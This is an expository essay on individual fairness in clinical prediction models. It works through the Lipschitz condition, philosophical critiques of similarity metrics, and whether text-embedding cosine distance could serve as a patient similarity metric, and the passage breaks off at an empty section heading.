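# Choosing a similarity metric for fair clinical AI, and whether text-embedding distance can serve as one

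## What does it mean to treat similar patients similarly?

Individual fairness requires that individuals who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions. Researchers apply it to many kinds of algorithms, including clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Checking it requires a similarity metric, a function that measures how far apart two individuals are for a given decision, where 0 means they should receive the same decision. A good metric for medicine is hard to find. Some recent work on language models derives one from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts and that are meant to place texts with similar meanings close together.

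A well-known source of concern about fairness in this field is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a model that predicted the future health needs of patients in the United States. The model used health-care costs as a stand-in for need, as Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) recount in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. Black patients had poorer access to care, so the model underestimated their needs compared with those of White patients.

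### Groups and individuals

That finding compares groups, as do most definitions of fairness. Group fairness requires that some statistic, such as the error rate, be equal across demographic groups. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, explain the definitions using an intensive care alert that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose the unit has 100 Black and 100 white patients, 20 in each group develop sepsis, and the alert fires in time for 16 of those 20 in each group. The alert catches 80% of cases in both groups, which satisfies a criterion called equal opportunity. Now suppose two of the patients who developed sepsis had arrived with the same temperature, blood pressure and blood results, but the alert fired for only one of them. Both rates are still 80%, yet the patient who got no warning could object that a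 similar patient got one. Individual fairness formalizes this objection by requiring that similar patients be treated similarly.

Equal opportunity is one of several related criteria. Demographic parity compares the share of patients in each group for whom the alert fires. Equalized odds compares false alarms as well as detected cases. Equal calibration means, for example, that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the predicted outcome in every group, according to the glossary for clinicians in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025). The philosopher Fleisher (2021) points out in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that many of these criteria are mutually incompatible. Counterfactual fairness is a separate type of criterion, which requires that a prediction would stay the same if the patient had belonged to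 another group.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness partly because a group can be mistreated even when both groups are selected at equal rates. An organisation can accept equal shares of two groups while choosing the best candidates from one and unqualified candidates from the other. A hospital could likewise give intensive care beds to equal shares of two groups, but choose the sickest patients from one and pick patients at random from the other.

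A breach of individual fairness is also easier to demonstrate. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of an individual notion of fairness should yield finite evidence of unfairness. In the sepsis example, that evidence is two patient records and two predictions.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the two approaches do not conflict in principle because they reflect the same moral and political concerns. It also warns that "individual" fairness does not mean judging each person case by case, as a clinician might hope to, since a model that treats everyone with the same features alike is still generalising.

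Group criteria still dominate in medicine. Of the 63 fairness metrics that Matos and colleagues found in the clinical prediction literature, 61 were group metrics. Every study in the review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* assessed group fairness. Xu and colleagues attribute the limited use of individual fairness to the difficulty of defining a suitable similarity metric.

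### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues turned the principle into an inequality. A classifier M assigns to each individual x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, here "alert" and "no alert". The classifier is fair if, for every pair of individuals x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This inequality is a Lipschitz condition, which means the decisions for two individuals may differ by no more than the distance between them. D, on the left, measures how far apart the two distributions over outcomes are. The similarity metric d, on the right, comes from outside the classifier, and who should set it is a separate question.

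A common choice for D is the total variation distance. It adds up, over all outcomes, the absolute difference between the two probabilities, and halves the sum:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

With only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two probabilities of an alert. Eva (2024) explains in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that a risk score can be treated the same way, because a predicted risk of 0.32 is also a distribution, with probability 0.32 that the patient has the condition and 0.68 that the patient does not.

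Suppose Patient A and Patient B are 0.10 apart. If the model predicts risks of 0.32 and 0.25, then D = ½(0.07 + 0.07) = 0.07, which is less than 0.10, so the pair passes. If it predicts 0.32 and 0.15, D is 0.17, and the pair fails.

A model can meet the fairness condition on its risk scores and still violate it on the actions those scores trigger. Suppose an alert fires whenever the risk reaches 0.30. Patient A, at 0.32, gets the alert and Patient B, at 0.25, does not, so the distance between the two decisions is 1, ten times what the metric allows. Fleisher cites a related objection by Johnson and Jordan, that a formal rule of treating like cases alike forbids sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by having the classifier make random decisions, with similar probabilities for similar people. Random decisions do little harm in online advertising,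 their leading example, but are much harder to defend on a hospital ward. A clinical test of individual fairness will therefore usually have to assess the risk scores and the cutoff separately.

Many classifiers can satisfy the condition for the same d. Dwork and colleagues choose among them with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to giving each outcome to each individual. They select the classifier with the lowest expected loss that satisfies the inequality for every pair, which linear programming can find efficiently.

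For example, a hospital might believe that Patient A needs an alert and Patient C does not, and assign a loss of 3 to missing A and 1 to a needless alert for C. Without the constraint, it would always alert for A and never for C, with no expected loss. If d(A, C) = 0.10, the two alert probabilities can differ by at most 0.10. The hospital then minimises its expected loss by always alerting for A and alerting for C with probability 0.90, for an expected loss of 0.90. This is the right result if the hospital was mistaken and the two patients are alike. If they do need different decisions, A and C are a wrongly close pair, and C receives a needless alert 90% of the time. The optimisation gives the same result in both cases because it treats d as correct.

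### The scale of the metric

Doubling every distance changes the verdicts, even though the order of the patients stays the same. Whoever was closest to Patient A, for example, is still the closest.

| Predicted risks | Difference D | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 and 0.25 | 0.07 | fails | passes | passes |
| 0.32 and 0.15 | 0.17 | fails | fails | passes |

Later papers often make this freedom of scale explicit. *FairExpand* (2025) writes the condition as D ≤ L × d, with a constant L greater than 0, and *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same form. Setting L to 2 has the same effect as doubling every distance. Castelnovo and colleagues add that any smooth model satisfies the condition under ordinary Euclidean distance between patients' features, which is "not a very interesting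 notion of fairness". A report that a model "is individually fair" therefore means little unless it states the scale and the reason for choosing it. For total variation distance, Dwork and colleagues ask that d be very close to 0 for similar individuals and close to 1 for very dissimilar ones. This leaves the distances in between, where most pairs of patients will fall, to judgement.

The choice of D also matters, especially for rare conditions. Risks of 0.01 and 0.04 differ by 0.03, so two patients with these risks pass if they are 0.10 apart. Dwork and colleagues also offer a relative measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. Here that ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.39, far above 0.10, so the same pair fails. Whether a fourfold difference in a small risk should count as small depends on the disease and on what the clinician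 would do about it.

### What a fair classifier may still do

A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies the inequality under any metric, because the left side is 0 for every pair. Dwork and colleagues use this to show that a fair classifier always exists. Fleisher objects that a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant treats everyone similarly but is still unjust to the able applicants. Likewise, a sepsis alert that never fires treats all patients similarly but fails those who have sepsis.

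In Fleisher's other, subtler case, the makers of a risk score that satisfies the condition raise everyone's score by the same amount. The differences between people's scores don't change, so the score still satisfies the condition, even though it now overstates everyone's risk.

The loss function offers some protection, because a useless alert leads to deaths, and a hospital that counts those deaths in the loss will not choose it. But that protection comes from the hospital's aims, not from the fairness constraint.

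The inequality also limits how much treatment can differ between patients without ever requiring it to differ. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) notes that making the same decision for highly dissimilar people does not violate it. Fairness in medicine usually requires more. The glossary in Matos and colleagues defines equity as treating equals equally and unequals unequally, where "equals" are individuals with a similar clinical presentation. A model that gives a patient in septic shock the same low risk score as a patient with a cold satisfies the Lipschitz condition but fails that standard.

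Eva states the missing half as an inverse condition, D ≥ d, and considers it at least as compelling as the original. Most metrics could not satisfy both conditions at once, however, because the difference in risk would have to equal the distance for every pair of patients. For example, if three patients all lie 0.10 from one another, their risks cannot all differ by exactly 0.10. A workable lower bound would have to be looser, such as a minimum difference in risk between patients whom clinicians agree are far apart.

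The condition does not guarantee group fairness either. Dwork and colleagues proved that it yields equal rates between two groups only when the metric already places the groups close together.

### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

Dwork and colleagues said that AALIM, a cardiology project that searched for similar patients using heart sounds, ultrasound videos and physicians' reports, might serve as a starting point for a medical similarity metric, but that it did not yet supply the distance they needed. Text embeddings already provide a distance between any two patients whose cases have been written down.

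Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe the usual way to build a text embedding. A language model reads the text and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. A pooling step then merges these into a single vector of fixed length, however long the text. Pooling can be as simple as keeping only one of the vectors. According to *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), Google's Gemini Embedding and the open-source Qwen3 models keep the one for the last token.

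The network then goes through contrastive training. Developers supply an anchor text, a related text and a number of unrelated ones, and adjust the network so that the related text moves closer to the anchor and the others move away. For a similarity function s and a setting τ called the temperature, the usual loss is

−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the similarity of the anchor to the related text and each sᵢ⁻ its similarity to an unrelated one. With τ = 0.1, one related text at 0.8 and one unrelated text at 0.6, the loss is about 0.13. Pushing the unrelated text down to 0.3 cuts it to about 0.007.

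What counts as "related" here depends on the training pairs. Zhang and colleagues list web page titles paired with body text, forum questions with answers, and posts with comments, as well as hand-labelled collections. Some of the material is biomedical. These pairs record that two texts belong together, which doesn't mean that two patients need the same treatment.

To compare two embeddings, most users compute the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

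cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If two patients' descriptions have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine, or 0.04. Replacing (4, 3) with (8, 6) gives the same distance, because the cosine depends only on the vectors' directions.

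### Whether embedding distance qualifies

In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 from an individual to itself. Embedding distance meets all three requirements. A cosine never exceeds 1, so one minus a cosine is never negative. Swapping x and y doesn't change the formula. The angle between a vector and itself is zero, so the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0.

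A true metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to y through a third point z can't be shorter than going directly. Schubert (2021) notes in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* that one minus cosine breaks this rule. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the direct distance between the outer two is 1, but each half of the detour through the middle one is only 0.293, for a total of 0.586.

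If the patients at 0° and 90° are alone in the data, their risks may differ by as much as 1. Adding the patient at 45° lowers that limit to 0.59, the sum of the limits for the two shorter comparisons. With patients at every 10°, the limit falls to about 0.14, and a still denser chain would push it towards zero, leaving only the constant classifier. Real records are unlikely to form so neat a chain, but how differently a model may treat two patients would still depend on who else is in the data.

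Schubert gives two remedies that are true metrics: the angle itself and the square root of 2 − 2cos(x, y). The second turns the distance of 0.04 in the example above into 0.28. Risks of 0.32 and 0.15 differ by 0.17, so they fail at 0.04 but pass at 0.28. A purely mathematical repair has therefore changed the result of the fairness test. According to Fleisher, most later work on individual fairness assumes a true metric. The proofs of Dwork and colleagues also use the triangle inequality.

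Raw cosines also pose a problem of scale. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that the cosines of related texts, even texts of opposite sentiment, typically span a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide. If the notes from one ward behave the same way, with cosines between 0.85 and 0.93, all the distances lie between 0.07 and 0.15. A difference in risk of 0.05 is then smaller than every distance and always passes, while a difference of 0.20 is larger than every distance and always fails, however similar the two patients are. Someone has to stretch the scale to make the distances distinguish between pairs, and which pairs count as treated unfairly depends on how much they stretch it.

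## Who decides which patients count as similar?

Whoever supplies the distance between every two patients decides much of what the test will count as unfair. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose this metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they did not want the classifier's maker to choose it. Ideally, they wrote, the metric expresses ground truth, meaning how alike two people really are for the decision at hand. Where that is unknown, it should express the best approximation that society can agree on. They assumed that the metric would be public and open to discussion and continual refinement.

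This arrangement is openly based on distrust of the company that wants to classify people. In the advertising example, the company expresses its preferences through the loss function but cannot set the distances between people. Similarly, the developer of a sepsis alert could specify how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but could not declare two patients dissimilar to justify treating them differently.

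Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying their assumption that a metric is available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They noted that lenders already compare people by credit scores, and colleges by combinations of grades and test scores, and argued that such metrics should be public. They also thought machine learning could build part of a metric, particularly the distances between members of the same group. Comparisons across groups, on which most complaints of discrimination depend, might need human insight and knowledge of the field.

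Dwork and colleagues left extracting a fairness metric from AALIM to future work. AALIM was a cardiology project meant to show a physician the consensus of other physicians who had seen similar patients. The researchers had in mind life insurers, some of which were then experimenting with data on food purchases and exercise habits to assess applicants' risk.

Fleisher doubts that AALIM would have worked as a fairness metric, because a system built for diagnosis is unlikely to contain the moral judgements that such a metric needs. This seems right, since two patients with the same heart murmur may look nearly identical to a cardiologist making a diagnosis but very different to a hospital deciding whom to operate on first.

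### Alike in which respects?

Aristotle held that justice gives equal shares to equals, and noted that people disagree about what makes them equal. In the *Politics*, he argues that when flutes are handed out to equally skilled players, those of nobler birth have no claim to better ones, because noble birth does not make anyone play better.

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the rule "treat like people alike" adds nothing to the standard used to decide who is alike. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so the rule must refer to the respects that matter for the treatment. In Westen's view, a standard that picks out those respects already determines how to treat each person. If a guideline calls for antibiotics whenever a patient has suspected sepsis and low blood pressure, two such patients should both get them because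 of the guideline, whether or not anyone compares them.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related complaint about similarity itself in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Each would group the bags differently, and none would be wrong.

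Erwin Chemerinsky, another legal scholar, answered Westen in *In Defense of Equality* (1983). He argued that the principle of equality creates a presumption that people should be treated alike, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat them differently. A second answer is that Westen's argument works best where a standard already determines what each person should get, and there is often no such standard for a risk score. Perhaps nobody knows whether Patient A's risk of sepsis is 0.32 or 0.25, but clinicians can still agree that A and a patient with the same readings should not receive scores of 0.32 and 0.15.

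Fleisher uses two imaginary universities to argue that individual fairness is empty. The first trains a model on its past admissions, and the model learns to prefer white applicants. This preference predicts success, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university practises affirmative action, and its metric places a white applicant with a score of 1400 on the SAT, an American admissions test, close to a Black applicant with 1250. Each university can construct a metric under which its model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Deciding which model is fair therefore requires a prior judgement about when it is fair to take account of race.

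A clinic that predicts missed appointments could face the same problem. If patients without a car miss more appointments, a metric built for accuracy will count them as different from patients who drive. Whether the clinic may then double-book their slots is a moral question that better data on car ownership will not settle.

Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, since anyone who applies it must already know what is fair to count. He also offers a reply he finds promising, which is that the metric can record moral judgements people have already made, and the Lipschitz condition can then find the cases where a model departs from them. Individual fairness would still not be a definition of fairness. A hospital checking a sepsis alert has little need for one, but it does need to know whose judgements went into the metric.

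### Values without a common scale

Combining judgements into a metric assumes that they fit on one scale. Fleisher argues that they sometimes cannot, because some moral values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure lets people trade one against another.

In his example, an admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee, reasonably, still cannot decide. If the two had been exactly tied before, the extra 20 points should have led the committee to choose Claire.

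Fleisher turns this into distances by adding an ideal applicant, Alice. Write A for Alice, B for Bridget, C for Claire and C⁺ for Claire after the retake. Since the committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, he takes them to be equally far from Alice, both before and after the retake. Yet the retake clearly brought Claire closer to the ideal:

d(A, B) = d(A, C), d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺), d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C).

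The two equations imply that d(A, C) and d(A, C⁺) are the same, which the inequality denies. No set of numbers satisfies all three.

The weak step in the argument is inferring equal distances from the committee's indecision. The committee could put Bridget at a distance of 0.30 from Alice, and Claire at 0.30 before the retake and 0.29 after it, and regard a difference of 0.01 as too small to decide an admission. A similarity metric limits how differently two people may be treated, but it does not have to rank them. Still, someone must decide how far a record of volunteering is from a science prize, and a committee that cannot weigh the two has little basis for choosing any number.

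The strength of Fleisher's objection in medicine depends on the decision. A sepsis alert predicts a single outcome, so the people who set its metric can ask how much each difference between patients bears on the chance of sepsis. The objection is much stronger for decisions about who gets the last intensive care bed, which may require weighing urgency against the chance of survival. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, but notes that it would no longer record the size of differences and so would constrain decisions less. He thinks group criteria avoid the problem because they require only knowing each person's group.

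### Asking people

Several research groups have tried to obtain a metric by asking people how similar two individuals are, a method that a later section examines for clinicians. Fleisher objects that human judges share biases, many of them unconscious, which adding more judges does not remove.

Suppose a Black patient and a white patient should be 0.05 apart. If the judges err at random, some answering 0.02 and others 0.08, the average of many answers will be close to 0.05. But if the judges tend to overestimate the difference and their answers centre on 0.15, adding more judges will only bring the average closer to 0.15. The metric would then allow a gap in predicted risk three times as large as it should. Fleisher recommends using group criteria alongside any such metric because they can reveal a bias that shows only in the aggregate.

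Judges may also disagree. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 people about a kind of model used in child welfare, not medicine. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which since 2016 has given risk scores to staff who screen calls to a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, motivated the study. Eight participants were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. Each spent about 90 minutes on a video call, working through synthetic cases modelled on Allegheny County's data.

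The researchers first showed the 12 participants 14 pairs of cases without the model's predictions. For each pair, participants could say that both cases should get the same classification, that only one should count as high risk, or that they had no opinion or were not comfortable answering. All 12 agreed on just one pair, in which the allegation against one family was more serious. At least 10 gave the same answer on only five pairs. Most wanted equal priority for cases that differed only in the family's race, the child's gender or the alleged perpetrator's gender. When only the child's age differed, six gave priority to the younger child and five wanted the cases treated equally.

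Some participants invented a story to fill in what the record left out. Others compared the cases one feature at a time, and one of them decided a pair by counting two features in favour of the first case and one in favour of the second. Participants struggled when the cases differed in many features, as two real patients nearly always do. Some called a decision unfair because they thought the model had got one case wrong, without comparing that case with any other.

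The twelve participants largely agreed that race or gender alone should make no difference and that a more serious allegation should. They disagreed about the child's age and about some of the pairs that differed in several features at once, and a metric must assign a number to those differences too. Twelve people are too few to show what any community thinks, but their disagreements suggest that a survey may not yield "society's best approximation".

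Dwork and colleagues also raised the possibility of letting each person choose which attributes the metric takes into account. Eva objects that someone from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that does not account for racial bias. He argues that it would be strange if that choice made the model's treatment of them fair.

### Asking another algorithm

A metric could instead come from a second model that finds the characteristics that best predict the outcome and weights them accordingly. Two patients would then be similar if they matched on the characteristics that predict sepsis. Eva argues that this leads to a regress, because the second model is itself a predictive algorithm. It too could be unfair, and checking it for individual fairness would require another metric. Exempting it from every fairness requirement means trusting it blindly. If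 it is checked by some other criterion, it is unclear why that criterion would not do for the first model too.

He adds that many models may predict an outcome equally well while using different characteristics, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One sepsis model might rely on blood pressure and another on blood tests. Each model yields a different similarity metric, and because the models are equally accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either metric.

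Both arguments apply to text embeddings, where the regress is harder to escape. Eva's second model at least learned to predict sepsis, but an embedding model learned which texts belong together, so its distances have no comparable link to sepsis.

Eva proposes a criterion called base rate tracking, which compares groups and so doesn't require anyone to judge how similar two patients are. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the condition. The criterion requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 20% of one group and 12% of another develop sepsis, their average predicted risks should differ by 8 percentage points. A model that predicts an average risk of 25% for the first group and 12% for the second fails, because its averages differ by 13 points.

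This criterion also misses some errors. A model whose average scores for the two groups are 0.30 and 0.22 passes, although it overstates the risk in both groups by 0.10. A model also passes if it swaps the scores of a very sick patient and a healthy one in the same group, since the swap leaves the group's average unchanged. Eva concedes the second case, but replies that the Lipschitz condition can detect the swap only with a suitable metric, which he thinks nobody can find in a principled way. He adds that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would often detect swaps made on a large scale.

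Base rate tracking also requires judgements that people can dispute, because someone has to choose the groups and decide what counts as having the condition. If an auditor of the cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had also taken the base rates from costs, patients with poor access to care would have seemed to need less care, and the model could have passed. The criterion is a useful second check, but it doesn't help a patient who asks why the alert fired for the person in the next bed instead.

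### How a bad model can pass

Control of the metric matters because some metrics make the test worthless. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows this with the discrete metric, which sets the distance between any two different records at 1. If the records are so detailed that no two people share one, as with a full DNA sequence or a face photograph, every pair of people is at distance 1. Decisions measured on a scale from 0 to 1 can't differ by more than 1, so every possible model counts as individually fair. At the other extreme, a metric that sets every distance at 0 allows only a model that gives everyone the same prediction.

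Räz adds that the problem depends on how much weight a metric gives to the features that set one individual apart from everyone else, not on the discrete metric as such. Clinical notes are full of such features, since hardly any two match word for word. If an embedding model gives weight to a patient's hobbies or a doctor's phrasing, it adds distance between patients who need the same care, which permits a larger difference in their treatment.

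Using true outcomes to define similarity only partly solves the problem. Räz defines a version of individual fairness in which two people must receive the same prediction whenever their true outcomes have the same probabilities. This definition requires no judgement about which features matter. But in detailed data, few people are likely to share exactly the same probabilities, so the requirement would hardly restrict the model.

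Räz's formal proofs of gerrymandering concern something else, namely what a manipulator can do to the scores while the metric stays fixed. Any change that never increases the difference between two scores preserves individual fairness. One such change flattens part of the scale. For example, everyone between 0.40 and 0.50 receives 0.40, and everyone above 0.50 moves down by 0.10. Another folds the scale, so that the order of everyone between 0.40 and 0.50 is reversed and everyone above moves down by 0.20. Here is what happens to four patients from two groups:

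| Patient | Original risk | After flattening | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first patient | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Group 1, second patient | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Group 2, first patient | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group 2, second patient | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of Group 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average of Group 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Folding doesn't move any two patients further apart, so scores that satisfied the Lipschitz condition still do. But Group 1 now has the lower average risk, and the patient who originally had the highest risk now scores below both patients in Group 2. A hospital that gave beds to the patients with the highest scores would turn that patient away.

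Such manipulation works only when one group's scores are more concentrated than the other's in the range being altered. It need not be deliberate. Räz suggests that flattening could arise when developers normalise scores or sort them into risk bands, which is common in medicine. Checking group averages would reveal both changes shown in the table, and checking the order of the scores would reveal the folding.

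These cases strengthen Fleisher's objection that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. Someone who thinks it is enough could reply that his examples, the college that rejects everyone and the inflated risk score, are unjust or harmful but not, strictly speaking, unfair. Fleisher answers that an able applicant could rightly complain of unfairness, and that a notion of fairness too narrow to cover the complaint would be less useful for making machine learning ethical. The reply is even less convincing against folding, which can disadvantage one group in particular.

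### What two records can prove

Even so, individual fairness can support a particular person's complaint, which group criteria cannot do. Ben-David and colleagues begin with a student who is rejected by a university and later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The later success suggests the university made a mistake, but the charge of unfairness becomes much more convincing if the student can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

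They build this difference into their definitions. A fairness notion must compare people, so a decision about a single person can be wrong but not unfair. For an individual notion, the evidence of unfairness must involve no more than a fixed number of people, which is two for the Lipschitz condition, and it must remain proof whoever else is in the data. Equal selection rates fail this requirement because adding or removing a person can turn a fair result into an unfair one.

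Two patient records prove a breach of the Lipschitz condition only to someone who accepts the distance assigned between them. Ben-David and colleagues say that the condition in effect "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to the search for a suitable metric. They report that people often use whatever metric is at hand without arguing that it captures what is relevant to the task. Many use the output layer of the model under test, which tends to justify the model's decisions after the fact instead of examining them independently.

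They also find that the condition can show that two similar people were treated differently, but not which of them was wronged, so a bad repair can satisfy it. If only one of 100 similar patients gets a referral to a specialist, the other 99 have grounds for complaint. Cancelling that referral would satisfy the condition with the fewest changed decisions, but it would make one patient worse off and nobody better off. Ben-David and colleagues therefore want any individual notion of fairness to identify who was mistreated.

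One of their suggestions needs no metric. If a model gives the favourable decision to several people, it must also give it to anyone whose features lie between theirs. A sepsis alert that fires at temperatures of 38.5 °C and 39.5 °C would have to fire at 39 °C for an otherwise identical patient. They say the rule makes sense where each feature pushes the outcome steadily in one direction. Temperature doesn't, because sepsis can cause a dangerously low temperature as well as a fever. Under the rule, a model that alerts for both would also have to alert for the normal temperatures in between. Someone with medical knowledge still has to choose and prepare the features.

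### Can an embedding serve as a public metric?

Defenders of individual fairness can accept much of this criticism and still answer that a metric makes moral judgements explicit. Hospitals decide which differences between patients matter whether or not they write the decision down, but writing it down lets others dispute it. Räz grants that making such choices explicit has some merit, but asks why people must express them as distances when other requirements, such as preserving the order of patients by need, could also express them.

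The defence is at its best with a metric that people can read. Consider a simple one for the sepsis alert, with each difference scaled to run from 0 to 1:

d = 0.6 × (difference in blood pressure) + 0.4 × (difference in temperature) + 0 × (difference in insurance status).

The formula may be medically unsound, but anyone can see its weights and propose different ones. A nurse could object that 0.4 is too high for temperature, and a patients' group could check that insurance has a weight of zero.

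An embedding distance also gives insurance status some weight, possibly zero, but nobody specified it. The developers chose the training texts and the training method, and the weight resulted from millions of adjustments to the network. Even if they publish every number in the model, no single one will show how much further apart two patients are because one of them is uninsured. The effect of insurance status may also vary with the wording of each note. The moral judgement that Fleisher says every metric requires is therefore hidden, and in a sense nobody made it.

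A hospital can recover part of what Dwork and colleagues wanted. It can publish the embedding model's name and version, its input text, the distance formula and the scale, and let clinicians and patients inspect a sample of pairs with their distances. Outsiders could then dispute the results, though not the reasons for them. The metric would still be awkward to revise, because retraining an embedding model to correct one kind of comparison may shift all the others, whereas changing the weight on temperature in the written formula doesn't affect the other two weights.

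A developer could try several embedding models and report the one under which the alert passes. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the embedding model and the scale before anyone sees the alert's predictions. If that model runs only on a company's servers, the body would also need a guarantee that the company will keep the same version available, or nobody could repeat the test.

Participants in the child welfare study could use a control panel to change the weight of each feature and see the cases rearranged by similarity. An embedding model has no such control for race or insurance, so reviewers have to change the words in a note and measure how far the patient's embedding moves.

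## Which facts about a patient should the metric count?

It makes sense to give insurance status a weight, or to change it in a note to see what happens, only after someone has decided whether insurance should count. Whether it should depends on the clinical decision being made. For example, four invented patients have infected gallbladders. Each needs an antibiotic, and a doctor might first think of a penicillin. A surgeon must also judge whether each patient is fit for surgery to remove the gallbladder.

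| Patient | Age | Severe penicillin allergy | Heart failure | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 41 | yes | none | normal |
| Omar | 43 | no | none | normal |
| Petra | 70 | yes | severe | normal |
| Sam | 72 | no | severe | poor |

The allergy matters most for the antibiotic, because a penicillin could kill Nora or Petra. Heart failure matters most for the operation. Kidney function matters for both. According to Healio's *NKF-ASN task force outlines challenges with GFR measurement and race* (2021), doctors use estimates of it to judge the risk of surgical complications and also to start, stop and dose drugs. A hospital might therefore use two metrics, in which each difference counts as 0 or 1 and the weights are only illustrative:

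d(antibiotic) = 0.8 × (difference in allergy) + 0.2 × (difference in kidney function)

d(operation) = 0.7 × (difference in heart failure) + 0.3 × (difference in kidney function)

| Pair | Distance for the antibiotic | Distance for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nora and Omar | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nora and Petra | 0 | 0.7 |
| Nora and Sam | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Omar and Petra | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Omar and Sam | 0.2 | 1.0 |
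| Petra and Sam | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Nora's nearest neighbour is Petra for the antibiotic and Omar for the operation, and the other three patients' nearest neighbours change too. Averaging the two metrics would put Nora and Omar 0.4 apart, which is too close for the antibiotic and too far for the operation. An embedding model that reads only the patients' notes has the same problem, because it gives each pair a single distance whatever the decision.

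Researchers often avoid choosing facts by using all of them. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for prioritising people on waiting lists for Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The model's developers measured similarity by the Euclidean distance between people's features. Unless the features are rescaled, that distance depends on their units. Nora is 2 years younger than Omar and 29 years younger than Petra, so age in years would outweigh an allergy coded as 0 or 1, and Omar would be Nora's nearest neighbour even when the decision is about the antibiotic.

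### Sorting the facts

Most kinds of fact belong in the metric for some decisions and not for others.

| Kind of fact | A decision for which it should count | A decision for which it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that settles a diagnosis | Which antibiotic to give, once a culture has identified the bacterium | Whether the patient's heart can withstand an anaesthetic |
| Contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) | Whether to give the drug it rules out | Whether to give an unrelated drug |
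| Severity | Whether to admit a patient to intensive care | Whether to offer a flu vaccine |
| Time course | Whether a stroke patient can still have a clot-dissolving drug | Whether to advise the same patient to stop smoking |
| Age | How likely sepsis is | Whether to offer a cataract operation to someone fit for it |
| Sex | Whether to prescribe a drug that can harm a fetus | Whether to treat the pain of a broken wrist |
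| Race | Rarely any, and only while no better measurement exists | Whether to refer a patient for a kidney transplant |
| Social circumstances | Whether a patient can manage treatment at home | Whether the patient needs treatment |
| The patient's values | Whether to attempt resuscitation | How likely resuscitation is to work |

A weighted sum of these facts will not always work, because one fact can change how much another matters. Once a biopsy has confirmed cancer, it hardly matters for the diagnosis whether the earlier scan looked suspicious. The meaning of a laboratory value can also depend on earlier results. Suppose two patients both have a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. If the first has had that value for five years and the second had 0.9 yesterday, only the second has an emergency. A metric that compares only today's results would wrongly rate the two patients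 as similar.

### Allergies and cutoffs

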